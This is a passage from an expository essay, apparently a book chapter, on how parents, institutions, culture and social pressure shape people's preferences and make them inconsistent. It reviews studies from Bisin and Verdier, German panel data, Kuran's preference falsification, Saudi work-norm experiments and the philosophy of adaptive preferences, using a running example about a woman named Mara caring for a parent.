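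The efforts in the example fit this rule if *V* is 0.625 for minority parents and 0.5 for majority parents. As the minority grows, its parents make less effort and the other parents make more, until both groups make an effort of about 0.28. By then the former minority makes up 56% of the population, because a trait's share settles at its own *V* divided by the sum of the two. A minority could settle at 20% if its parents' *V* were a quarter of the majority's. If it shrank below that share, its parents would try harder than majority parents and the share would recover. The model therefore predicts that small groups survive. It also allows a trait to spread without making anyone who holds it better off.

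Some evidence supports the behaviour that the model assumes. In *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), Bisin and Verdier argue that members of ethnic and religious minorities search harder for a spouse from their own group and spend more on passing on its traits. But the prediction of lasting diversity depends on family and society being substitutes. Patacchini and Zenou (2016), who study the transmission of religion, allow for the opposite case, in which parents do more when the people around them share the trait, and this pushes a population towards uniformity. Diversity also depends on how much parents dislike each alternative to their own trait. In a version described in the 2023 review, with two extreme ideologies and a moderate one, moderates die out if parents at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre. Since nobody observes these dislikes directly,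 the model is more useful for showing what could keep values diverse than for forecasting which values will last.

### Risk and trust in German families

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2008), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes*, looked for evidence that parents pass on their attitudes to risk and trust. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey that interviews every adult in a household and follows children after they move out. Their sample included 3,751 children, aged 25 on average, and both parents of each child. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and answered three questions about how far they trusted people. In separate field experiments, answers to these questions had predicted how people gambled and how much money they entrusted to a stranger.

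Dohmen and colleagues found that when one parent's willingness to take risks was a standard deviation higher, the child's was about 0.16 standard deviations higher, with similar results for mothers and fathers. If both parents were a standard deviation above average, the child was about 0.32 above, a difference as large as that between people 15 years apart in age. These figures barely changed after accounting for income, schooling, religion, health and region. Children's trust was more closely related to their mothers' trust than to their fathers'.

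Parents and children are unlikely to have answered alike because they compared notes, since interviewers were told to question family members separately and the resemblance also appeared among the 40% of children who lived apart from both parents. A shared habit of ticking high numbers on rating scales would not explain why a parent's willingness to take risks when driving predicted the child's, even after allowing for both their answers about money, health, sport and careers.

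Dohmen and colleagues also found the other two influences in Bisin and Verdier's theory. Spouses had similar attitudes, and newly married couples were about as similar as other couples, so people seem to choose similar partners rather than grow alike. Children's attitudes followed the average in their region, even after accounting for their parents' attitudes.

Still, parents' answers account for only about 8% of the variation in their children's. This estimate combines the two effects of 0.16 with a correlation of roughly 0.5 between spouses' answers. The effect of one parent's risk attitude grows by about half when the calculation leaves out the other parent, which implies a correlation of that size. The true share is probably higher than 8%, because single survey questions are noisy, but someone who knew only what Mara's parents thought about risk would still know little about what Mara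 thinks.

If parents pass on attitudes by making an effort, those who do more should have children who resemble them more. Zumbuehl, Dohmen and Pfann (2020) tested this in *Parental Involvement and the Intergenerational Transmission of Economic Preferences*, using the same survey. They measured involvement by combining 13 answers about matters such as help with school and talking over the child's worries. Children of more involved parents were closer to them in risk and trust attitudes. These children were also more conscientious and felt more in control of their lives, which suggests that some parents aim to raise a child who will do well rather than a copy of themselves. But the more involved parents were also better educated, better paid and older, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that their involvement made the difference.

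### Genes or upbringing

Parents give their children both genes and an upbringing, and either could make family members alike. Researchers use twin studies to try to separate the two. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. Suppose, hypothetically, that willingness to take risks correlated at 0.35 between identical twins and at 0.20 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives 0.30 as the share of variation due to genes. The shared home would account for 0.05, and the other 0.65 would come from experiences that twins do not share and errors in their answers.

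Twin studies assume that parents and teachers treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. If that assumption is wrong, the studies count some of the effect of treatment as genetic. Adoption studies avoid this problem, because a child's resemblance to unrelated adoptive parents cannot come from shared genes. But they are also limited, because agencies screen adoptive parents and may match children to them.

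Twin research finds a genetic contribution to preferences. Zumbuehl and colleagues cite a 2009 study of Swedish twins by David Cesarini and others as evidence that nature and nurture both play a part. Even when genes explain only a modest share of the variation in a preference, they can account for much of the resemblance within families. If that share were 0.30, an invented figure, and parents did not resemble each other, genes alone would produce a correlation of 0.15 between a parent and a child. The correlation for risk in the German data is about 0.24, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to teaching, or to treat *d* in Bisin and Verdier's model as a pure measure of parents' effort.

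Some of the German findings are hard to explain by genes. Dohmen and colleagues report that firstborn children resemble their parents in risk attitudes slightly more than younger siblings do, with the correlation falling by 0.02 to 0.03 for each step down the birth order. Firstborns don't inherit more of a parent's genes than their siblings do, but they probably get more of the parent's undivided attention. The effect is small, though. Political institutions sometimes change a whole population's surroundings without changing its genes, and those cases offer better evidence that people can acquire preferences from their surroundings.

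### How institutions change preferences

Bowles describes five ways markets and other economic institutions could affect what people want. The simplest is framing. People choose differently from the same options depending on whether a market presents them. If Mara sees care on a price list, she may think of it as a purchase. Institutions also affect motivation, because pay and choice can change how competent and self-directed people feel. If the state paid Mara to look after her parent, she might come to think of it as a job.

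Third, institutions shape norms by influencing who meets whom, how often, and on what terms. A daughter who neglects her parent loses her good name where neighbours deal with each other for decades, but that threat is weaker in a city where she can change her doctor, landlord and friends. Fourth, the tasks people do all day can change their values in the rest of their lives. Finally, institutions change how people learn, for instance by moving children from the care of grandparents into schools.

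People's behaviour can change while their preferences stay the same. If a subsidy made care homes cheap and Mara chose one, she might be acting on the preferences she always had. If she still favoured care homes after the subsidy ended, or in a country that never had one, the subsidy would have changed her preferences too. Bowles therefore counts a preference as changed only when people carry it into situations unlike the one in which they learned it. He uses "preference" broadly, to mean any lasting reason for behaviour, including values and habits.

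He describes several ways this can happen. People can come to like what they do habitually, simply through repeated exposure. They can also apply what worked in one task to the rest of life. In experiments by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in the 1960s, less than four hours of carefully chosen tasks changed people's views on how to organise a work group, and even some of their abstract values about the individual and society, although nobody had mentioned these subjects. The psychologist Leon Festinger suggested that people also adjust their opinions to fit what they find themselves doing. For example, a factory worker promoted to foreman starts giving orders, which clashes with his old opinion of foremen, and he soon thinks as other foremen do.

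Bowles admits that the evidence for most of his five effects would not convince a confirmed sceptic. Societies with different institutions also differ in religion, wealth and history, and people who already held particular values may have built the institutions. Researchers need a case in which outsiders imposed different institutions on similar people.

### The division of Germany

From 1949 to 1990, Germany was divided into a communist state in the east and a market economy in the west, along a border that owed more to the occupying armies than to what residents wanted. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for economic incentives. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. The two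 groups were converging, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would close in one to two generations.

The German Socio-Economic Panel asked in 1997, 2002 and 2017 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people in need of care. The five possible answers ranged from “only the state” to “only private forces”. In 1997, people who had lived in East Germany before reunification were between 14.8 and 17.8 percentage points more likely than West Germans to answer only or mostly the state. Compared with 1997, the gaps were 3.6 to 6.5 points smaller in 2002 and 4.4 to 11.5 points smaller in 2017.

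Most of the movement therefore came early. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the gap did not narrow significantly after 2002. Later convergence came mainly from younger people replacing older ones in the survey. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, the gap over security for people in need of care would take about 200 years to close. That figure extrapolates from a change too small to distinguish from zero, so it is not a forecast, but it makes the original estimate of one or two generations look optimistic. West Germans moved as well, towards more support for the state.

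The comparison assumes that East and West Germans were alike before the division, which the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann disputed in 2020. They documented earlier differences between the two regions and argued that the people who left the East between 1949 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961 differed from those who stayed. If people who disliked a strong state were more likely to leave, East Germans would favour one more than West Germans even if communism had persuaded nobody.

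Researchers who defend the comparison between East and West Germans point to two patterns. The gap is wider among people who spent more years under the two systems, and the same individuals changed their answers after reunification. The first pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the oldest East Germans were also those who had been free to leave as adults. But the gap is also wider among people born from 1946 to 1960 than among those born later, and the older group were at most 15 when the Wall went up, though their parents could have taken them west. The second pattern is more convincing, since a fixed difference from before the war would not shrink among the same people over five years. Even so, the first answers were collected in 1997, seven years after reunification, when East Germans had also been through mass unemployment. Allowing for regional unemployment reduces the 1997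 gap but does not remove it. Living under communism probably did change what people expected of the state, but the 1997 gap may overstate the effect.

Some of the difference has passed to people who never lived under communism. Among roughly 870 Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one parent from the East leaned more towards the state on all five questions, though the difference was clearly significant only for families and borderline for old age. Being born in an eastern state made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for where the parents had lived. Parents' answers predicted their children's on all five questions, in both parts of the country.

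That pattern suggests that families passed on the attitude more than schools and neighbours did, but the evidence is thin. Most people born in the East have parents from the East, so researchers can separate the two influences only in the minority whose families had moved. Genes are unlikely to explain the difference, unless the people who left before 1961 differed genetically from those who stayed. Mara's opinion that families should look after their own could likewise come partly from an institution that closed before she was born.

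### Differences between countries and within them

Even if families and institutions strongly shape values, most of the variation in values can lie within countries rather than between them. Researchers usually measure this by dividing the variation in people's survey answers into a part between countries and a part within them. Suppose people rate the importance of family duty from 0 to 10, and the averages in two equally large countries are 6 and 7, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. The variance between the countries is 0.25 and the variance within them is 4, so differences between the countries account for about 6% of the total. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the second country would rate family duty higher than a random person from the first only about 64% of the time.

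Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, compared countries using three sets of surveys that measured values in different ways. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, another 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and the third 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People almost everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out that these results arose because people compared themselves with their compatriots or used the scales differently.

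Other data suggest a similar proportion. Among 144,857 workers from 31 major language groups, language group accounted for 7% to 17% of the variation in values. The rest came from differences among people who shared a language and from measurement error, which makes any group look more divided than it is.

Conformity values were the only ones for which Fischer and Schwartz found a pattern that would suit a measure of culture as a set of shared meanings. This makes some sense, since a society can enforce norms about how much people should defer to others' expectations. The finding also bears on Mara's survey answer, which stated a norm about grown children, because two countries could agree that family and freedom both matter and still differ widely in what they expect of a daughter.

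People may still learn their values from others even though the differences between countries are small. Bisin and Verdier's model produces lasting disagreement within one population through upbringing and imitation alone, and parents in every country may teach much the same things. But because the differences are small, knowing someone's nationality cannot replace asking what they value. A developer who gave Mara's assistant her country's average values would know only a little more about her than one who gave it the world's average values.

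### Whether adults keep changing

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of what happens to preferences after childhood. In the first, adults keep updating their preferences, so each new experience shifts the starting point for later survey answers. In the second, preferences have settled by adulthood, and although events and moods may change people's answers, the answers drift back.

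Three interviews with the same person can help distinguish these accounts. Suppose Mara says in the first interview that ageing parents should live with their children, and in the second that they should not. If she has updated her view, her third answer should match the second. If she has a settled tendency and one answer was a temporary departure from it, the third is as likely to match the first as the second. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of Americans three times between 2006 and 2014.

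One survey question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of them, or 129 people, should have repeated their second answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That count is too low, because the expected 129 already includes about half of the people who had really changed. About 37 lasting changes would produce the same figures, which is still under 2% of the sample.

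About 40% of the 183 items showed no evidence of lasting change, and by Kiley and Vaisey's count lasting change never exceeded 5% of the sample. The changes tended to involve public behaviour and high-profile issues, such as church attendance and confidence in the government, more than private attitudes. Yet public opinion does shift. In 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the question was dropped from the survey. If adults rarely change, most such shifts must come from younger people replacing older ones. A system trained to match a population's values would then go out of date even if nobody had changed their mind.

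The method misses some kinds of change. If everyone shifts in the same direction at once, the calculation excludes that shift as a change in the average. Random errors in the answers also make lasting change look temporary. The interviews with each person spanned only about four years, and most people do not become a parent, retire or lose a spouse in that time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running panels, cites growing evidence that attitudes change after such transitions, and proposes a model in which early experience has a lasting effect without ruling out later change. The German results fit this model, since adults changed in the first years after reunification and then largely stopped.

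People can give a stable answer without having thought it through, so stable averages do not refute Slovic's view that people often construct their preferences when asked. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* examines 544 items from 10 panel surveys to distinguish constructed answers from durable opinions.

Where age made a consistent difference to how much people updated, younger people usually changed more. On trust in other people, for example, lasting change disappeared after age 30. But on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people changed more. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form clear opinions on some matters until they have to think about them. Mara may have repeated her family's rule for decades without having to think about it. If so, an assistant that relied on what she said at 25 would be using an opinion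 from before she had a parent to care for.

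## How social influence makes preferences inconsistent

Other people can shape Mara's preferences without making them inconsistent. Showing that social influence caused an inconsistency requires showing how other people led her to hold opposing rankings of the same options, and that she would not have held them otherwise.

Other people could cause this inconsistency in at least three ways. They may have taught Mara conflicting norms, so that her answer depends on which one she has in mind. They may have taught her a norm that suited institutions she no longer lives under. Or she may tell each of them what they want to hear. If she only adjusts what she says, her preferences may be coherent even though her statements conflict.

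### Conflicting norms and the cues that trigger them

Suppose Mara's grandmother taught her that children care for their parents at home, while her teachers taught her that nobody should give up a career for relatives. She can hold both norms for years without trouble. Once her parent falls ill, a family photograph may remind her of the first norm, and an email from her employer may remind her of the second. Whether she thinks she should give up her career to care for her parent may depend on which she saw last.

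Experiments on people who grew up with two cultures come close to this situation. The psychologist Ying-yi Hong and colleagues showed students in Hong Kong pictures of either Chinese or American symbols, then asked them why one fish in a drawing was swimming ahead of a group. Students who had seen Chinese symbols were more likely to explain the fish's behaviour by the group around it than by the fish's own wishes. This is modest evidence, because the experiment tested how students interpreted a scene rather than what they would choose for a parent, and because other researchers have failed to reproduce many experiments in which a brief cue seemed to change behaviour.

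A better-known experiment changed only the name of a game. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students play several rounds of either the “Community Game” or the “Wall Street Game”. In the first round, about two thirds cooperated under the first name and about one third under the second. People who knew the players failed to predict which of them would cooperate, and expected the name to matter much less than it did. An experiment with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions, gave similar results.

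Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed success, according to a review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2023). Two confirmed it, two found differences that were not statistically significant, and two found no effect. The review also mentions three studies that found an effect in the opposite direction, although it later lists two of these as finding no effect. The effect tends to be weaker in larger groups than between two players. Most of the studies that found no effect compared a meaningful name with a neutral one, which is a weaker contrast than between a community and a stock exchange.

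Even where the effect is real, it may come from players' expectations of each other rather than from conflicting norms. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) also found more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game. But the difference disappeared when only one player had a choice, and also when the players moved in turn. If the name made people want to cooperate, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the name mainly affects expectations.

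A player with fixed preferences can respond to such a change in expectations. Suppose she values mutual cooperation at 3, defecting against a cooperator at 2 (because she would feel guilty), mutual defection at 1, and cooperating with a defector at 0. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so she should cooperate whenever *p* is above one half. A name that raises her estimate from 40% to 60% changes her choice, but she still ranks the four outcomes as before.

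Bernold and colleagues ran an experiment to separate preferences from expectations. They divided 188 people in Zurich among four versions of a game, called Community, Wall Street, Environment or just "Game". Players in groups of four received 20 points each and could put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. People contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name over ten rounds with changing partners, but not in a one-round game.

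A separate test of how much weight the players gave to other people's earnings produced much the same results whatever the game was called, which fits the view that the name doesn't change preferences. But those results predicted contributions best in the Community version, and players in the Wall Street version seemed to disregard their concern for others. The name may therefore affect which of their existing concerns people act on. The experiment is too small to settle this, because each version had only two sessions. Players in a session reacted to each other for ten rounds, so one unusually generous session could have produced much of the difference.

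The naming experiments are thus weaker evidence of incoherence than they seem. Someone who would take in her parent if her siblings helped, but not otherwise, has a consistent preference. If a brochure called “Family Care” made Mara expect more help from her brother than one called “Care Market”, she could respond to the two differently without contradicting herself. To show that conflicting norms are at work, an experiment would have to hold her expectations fixed and find that the name still affected her answer.

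### Norms that outlast the institutions they suited

A norm can also become hard to follow when circumstances change. Taking in a parent was easier in a household where one adult had no paid job and relatives lived next door. Mara may have learned to take in a parent in such a household, then learned in a city office that a good colleague is not absent for months. Each norm made sense where she learned it, but they conflict now that she has to follow both.

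Preferences can lag behind institutions. After reunification, East Germans' views of the state moved only part of the way towards those of West Germans. But a lag like this might only mean that a person consistently holds an old preference. Her preferences become incoherent if she also picks up a new one without dropping the old one.

Institutions in Qatar changed quickly. *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021) focuses on the country because citizens can get state jobs if they want them, and a generous welfare state and foreign domestic workers make childcare available. These conditions remove most of the economic obstacles to women's employment, which makes the cultural ones easier to study. The paper examines why patriarchal norms persist in conservative societies even as individual attitudes become more liberal. One possible answer is that people have changed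 their own views but not their beliefs about what others expect. If so, correcting those beliefs might be enough to weaken the norms.

The lag may also affect only some of a person's views. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* surveyed students at King Saud University in Riyadh and found that both men and women underestimated how many of their peers supported women's work. Three questions about the effect of women's work on the family produced markedly different patterns. Someone could sincerely accept that women may have jobs while keeping an older view of what mothers owe their children, and not notice a conflict until both views apply to the same woman.

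However, population surveys are poor evidence that this happens within individuals. If half of a country held the old norm and half held the new one, its average answers could look the same as if every citizen held both. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to ask the same people to rank the same options in the settings where each norm applies. This mechanism has the least direct evidence of the three.

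### Saying what the audience expects

Preference falsification means misstating one's preference because of the expected social consequences. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) used it to explain why major revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In his model, a person's private preference is the position she would take in a secret ballot. In public, she also gains from being known to hold a popular view and suffers for compromising her integrity, more so the further her statement is from what she thinks. Kuran assumes that she ignores her own effect on the outcome, since one voice among thousands changes very little.

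Suppose Mara's family has a custom of taking in ageing parents, and ten of her relatives meet to discuss it. Let *x* measure how strongly a relative privately wants to drop the custom, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of the ten who have already spoken against it. In a simple version of Kuran's model, a relative's benefit is (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*) from defending the custom and *S* + *x* from speaking against it. The first term in each sum is the gain in reputation, and the second is the value of being honest. Speaking against the custom becomes at least as attractive as defending it once *S* reaches 1 − *x*.

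Suppose the ten relatives have values of *x* from 1 down to 0.1, in steps of 0.1. The first will speak out even if nobody else has. The second needs one other person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to a cousin who needs nine. The first relative speaks, so the second does too, then the third, and so on until all ten have spoken against the custom.

Now suppose that the second relative is slightly more attached to the custom, with an *x* of 0.8 instead of 0.9, so she needs two people to speak before she does. The first relative speaks, but nobody is willing to speak second. The average of *x* falls only from 0.55 to 0.54, but the number of people who speak out falls from ten to one.

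The two families want almost the same thing, but an outsider would probably think that the first had abandoned the custom and that the second had one rebel. The first family's unanimity is also misleading, because a cousin with an *x* of 0.1, who almost entirely supports the custom, now speaks against it. Pressure to conform can hide discontent, and it can also make people express more discontent than they feel.

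The example is a small version of one in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* by the sociologist Granovetter (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds for joining a riot that run from 0 to 99. All of them riot, but if the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. He suggested that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He warned against inferring what individuals are like from what a group does.

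Real groups are probably less fragile than this. In Granovetter's model, people never act before their thresholds are met and always act afterwards. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who were merely more likely to act as more of the others did, and found that a small amount of such randomness largely removed the unpredictability. By their formula, at the lower of their two main noise levels, each of the two relatives who need two others would have about a 12% chance of speaking at any moment when only one person had spoken, so one of them may well speak before the meeting ends. The sharp drop from ten speakers to one depends on everyone following their threshold exactly, although the gap between public and private views doesn't.

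Kuran's own evidence comes from history. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would lead the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran argues that many Iranians hid their opposition while it looked weak, then revealed it as others did. In *Now out of Never*, he gives the same explanation for why Eastern Europe's revolutions in 1989 came as a surprise. His model also explains why some supporters stood by the Shah after it had become dangerous, since they would have found it hardest to pretend they had changed sides.

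Revolutions are hard to use as a test, though, because nobody measured private opinion beforehand. Some Iranians may have changed their minds during the revolution, and others had good reason to claim afterwards that they had always opposed the Shah. A stronger test would measure private opinion while the old norm is still in force.

### What Saudi men think, and what they think other men think

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of 30 from the same area. On average, a participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, and were paid for accuracy. About three quarters guessed too low.

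A random half of the men learned the true number. All of them then chose between an online gift card and registering their wives with a job-matching app. Among men who were not told the number, 23% chose the app. Learning it raised this by 9 percentage points, and the whole effect came from men who had underestimated support. Three to five months later, the men who had been told reported that 16% of their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% for the others. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had jobs.

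Bursztyn and colleagues believe that the correction changed what men thought others would accept, not what the men themselves wanted. The researchers did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so they cannot rule out that some changed their minds. But most of the men already approved of women working, and the effect was just as large among those men alone.

If the interpretation is right, these men were neither incoherent nor, in most cases, lying. In a later national survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged other men's views most. A norm can survive this way even if no one defends it, because everyone takes the others' silence for agreement. A man who approves of women working but expects his neighbours to disapprove is weighing two things he cares about, and he has misjudged one of them.

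Misperception also explains only part of the gap between what the men said and what they did. Among men who received no correction, approval exceeded sign-ups by 64 percentage points, and correcting the misperception closed about a seventh of that gap. The rest is not necessarily a contradiction, because a man can believe that women should be allowed to work and still prefer a gift card to an app, perhaps because his wife does not want a job.

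The misperception found in Saudi Arabia also occurs in the United States. In *Should Mothers Work?*, Cortes, Kosar and colleagues asked Americans to recommend how much a mother with a young child should work. Respondents overestimated how conservative the people around them were, and their recommendations shifted when they learned what those people believed.

Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in their national survey of about 1,500 married Saudi men to check whether the men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, even anonymously. People see a list of statements and report only how many they agree with. A random group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added. In an invented example, if the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.9, then about 80% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has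 revealed an opinion on it. In the Saudi survey, estimated support for women working was 80% using this method, compared with 82% when the men answered directly.

So the comparison gives little sign that the men exaggerated their support, though it could easily miss a small exaggeration. With 400 people per list and a standard deviation of one statement, the estimate would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. A 2020 review of list experiments by Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor found that direct answers to sensitive questions are typically biased by less than ten points, and hardly at all on some topics. Most people seem to answer most anonymous surveys honestly. They may answer differently when talking to an aunt who will remember what they said, and list experiments do not measure that.

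### People who gain from the answers they induce

Some of the people who influence Mara's answers have something to gain from them. In the family whose discussion stalled after one speaker, a care-home company could change the result by paying one guest to speak against the custom. The two relatives who wait for two others to speak first would then speak, and the rest would follow. The company would only need to make its side look slightly larger than it was, without changing anyone's private view or knowing what most of the family thought. This is presumably why advertisers use testimonials and political parties try to fill the halls where they hold events.

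Another experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues shows how well such a message can work in a real labour market. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a one-day job phoning people from home and a similar job interviewing them in malls for 20% more pay. Before choosing, some learned that 82% of young married men in the national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to 26%. The message was true, and the better-paid job may well have suited the women. But an employer or a political party could send a false message for the same purpose, and people who rarely discuss the subject would struggle to notice.

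Governments that depend on people staying silent have the opposite interest. Kuran argues that revolutionary regimes repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution, because their leaders have just seen how quickly apparent support can collapse. In the family example, an uncle who benefits from the custom would only need to discourage the first person from speaking up.

When such influences compete, they can make one person's answers less consistent. A care home might advertise with a picture of a well-rested daughter, and a charity that opposes care homes with one of a grandmother at the family table. Each gains if Mara agrees with it when she signs a contract or makes a donation, and neither loses anything if her two answers conflict. A single advertiser with no rivals could leave her preferences perfectly consistent, so whether such influence discredits a preference is a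 separate question from whether it makes her preferences inconsistent.

### How groups make opinions fit together

Social groups also remove inconsistencies. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that few people work out for themselves how their political opinions fit together. Instead, they learn which views go together from politicians and other elites, who assemble the packages. Converse found that the opinions of candidates for Congress were much more closely connected than those of ordinary voters, so a candidate's view on one issue was a better guide to their view on another. On this account, voters' opinions were loosely connected because too little of the package had reached them, not because they had been influenced too much.

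Kuran's model suggests why people publicly adopt whole packages of political positions. He assumes that a person who takes an independent position earns no reputation with either side, because parties deal harshly with supporters who think for themselves. Someone with moderate views therefore does best by adopting one party's position in full. Public opinion looks orderly partly because some people falsify their preferences.

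Which opinions get packaged together may also be partly an accident. Macy and Evtushenko point to an earlier experiment by Macy and others on how political alignments form. Democrats and Republicans in several separate groups gave their views on unfamiliar issues after seeing which party's supporters had agreed so far. The side each party took varied between groups, depending on what the first few people happened to say. A voter whose opinions line up neatly may therefore have adopted them from her party, including some that she would have rejected if the first few people had answered differently.

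Converse's kind of consistency, in which one opinion predicts another across a population, is also weaker than the kind a single ranking requires. A loyal party member may oppose both higher taxes and public care homes every time someone asks, yet still choose one bet over another and put a higher price on the one she rejected. Even so, a party or a church can make her answers more stable over time and across contexts than they might be if she formed them alone.

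Mara's consistency seems to depend more on how many separate groups she answers to than on how strongly any one of them influences her. If her family, colleagues and friends all belonged to one congregation, she would hear the same rule from everyone and have one audience to please. In a city where these groups never meet, she can tell each of them something different for years without anyone noticing.

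### What would remain without these influences

No experiment has measured how much of a person's inconsistency has social causes, so any estimate is a judgement. The presence of an audience and mistaken beliefs about other people probably explain much of the difference between what someone says in public, says in private and does. But these causes mostly make a coherent person look incoherent, and many of the differences should disappear when she can answer in confidence and knows what others think. Conflicting norms would make her preferences truly incoherent, but the evidence for this cause is weaker.

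Preference reversals would largely remain without social pressure, because neither choosing between two bets nor pricing one is likely to please or offend anybody. Choice blindness may be partly social. Someone who didn't object to an altered answer may have sincerely misread her own opinion, but she may also have been reluctant to tell a stranger that his form was wrong.

Removing social influence might even leave more gaps in a person's ranking. When Mara cannot weigh her parent's company against her own health, she can follow her grandmother's rule about what a daughter should do, without comparing the two. Without that rule, one fewer norm would conflict with her teachers' advice, but she might have no answer when the care home asks whether she wants the room.

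## Whether a value's origin counts against it

Mara learned from her grandmother that grown children should take in an ageing parent. If having a cause were enough to discredit a value, she would have to give up this one and all her others, including any standard she could use to choose replacements. So only some causes can discredit a value. Depending on how it was formed, a preference may be a poor guide to what is good for her or to what others owe her, it may not really be her own, or it may rest on a moral belief she has no good reason to hold.

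### Adaptive preferences

In an old fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such a utilitarian sees no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox who thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he expects not to get them, so his opinion is a poor reason to deny him the grapes.

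For Elster, an adaptive preference forms unconsciously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that the person turns away from what she cannot have to escape the discomfort of wanting it. Elster distinguishes this from learning, and from deliberately training oneself to want what is within reach. If Mara lost interest in help at home, her new preference would be adaptive only if the change happened without her noticing, and not if she had tried visiting carers and disliked them.

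The economist Amartya Sen gives a more serious example, from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Begon (2015) recounts in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illness. A government that allocated health care by complaints would have sent most of it to the men. Because these figures record how people described their health, the widows may have set a lower standard for being well without wanting health any less, but their answers were still a bad guide to who needed a doctor.

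*The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) discusses similar examples from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Women she met in Andhra Pradesh had no electricity, teachers or buses, and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. Nussbaum rejects Elster's focus on unconscious processes. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to what is possible, and is better off for it. Most adults have also given up hope of becoming the world's best opera singer, and people don't usually distrust their later career plans, even if they never consciously made that decision.

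Nussbaum therefore looks at what people want rather than how they came to want it. She lists central capabilities, opportunities she thinks every human life needs, such as those for bodily health, practical reasoning and emotional attachment. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) accepts that many people have preferred not to grant some items on her list, and argues that some existing preferences should not guide policy. According to Terlazzo, she never says exactly which preferences count as adaptive. On the broadest reading, a preference is adaptive if it reflects a failure to recognise the value of something on the list. Her examples suggest a narrower reading, on which unjust deprivation must also have caused that failure.

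The philosopher Serene Khader keeps the idea that some preferences are bad for the people who have them, but she drops the assumption that those people are irrational. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she defines an adaptive preference by three criteria: it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that did not support flourishing, and it seems likely that they would change it if they examined it and their conditions improved.

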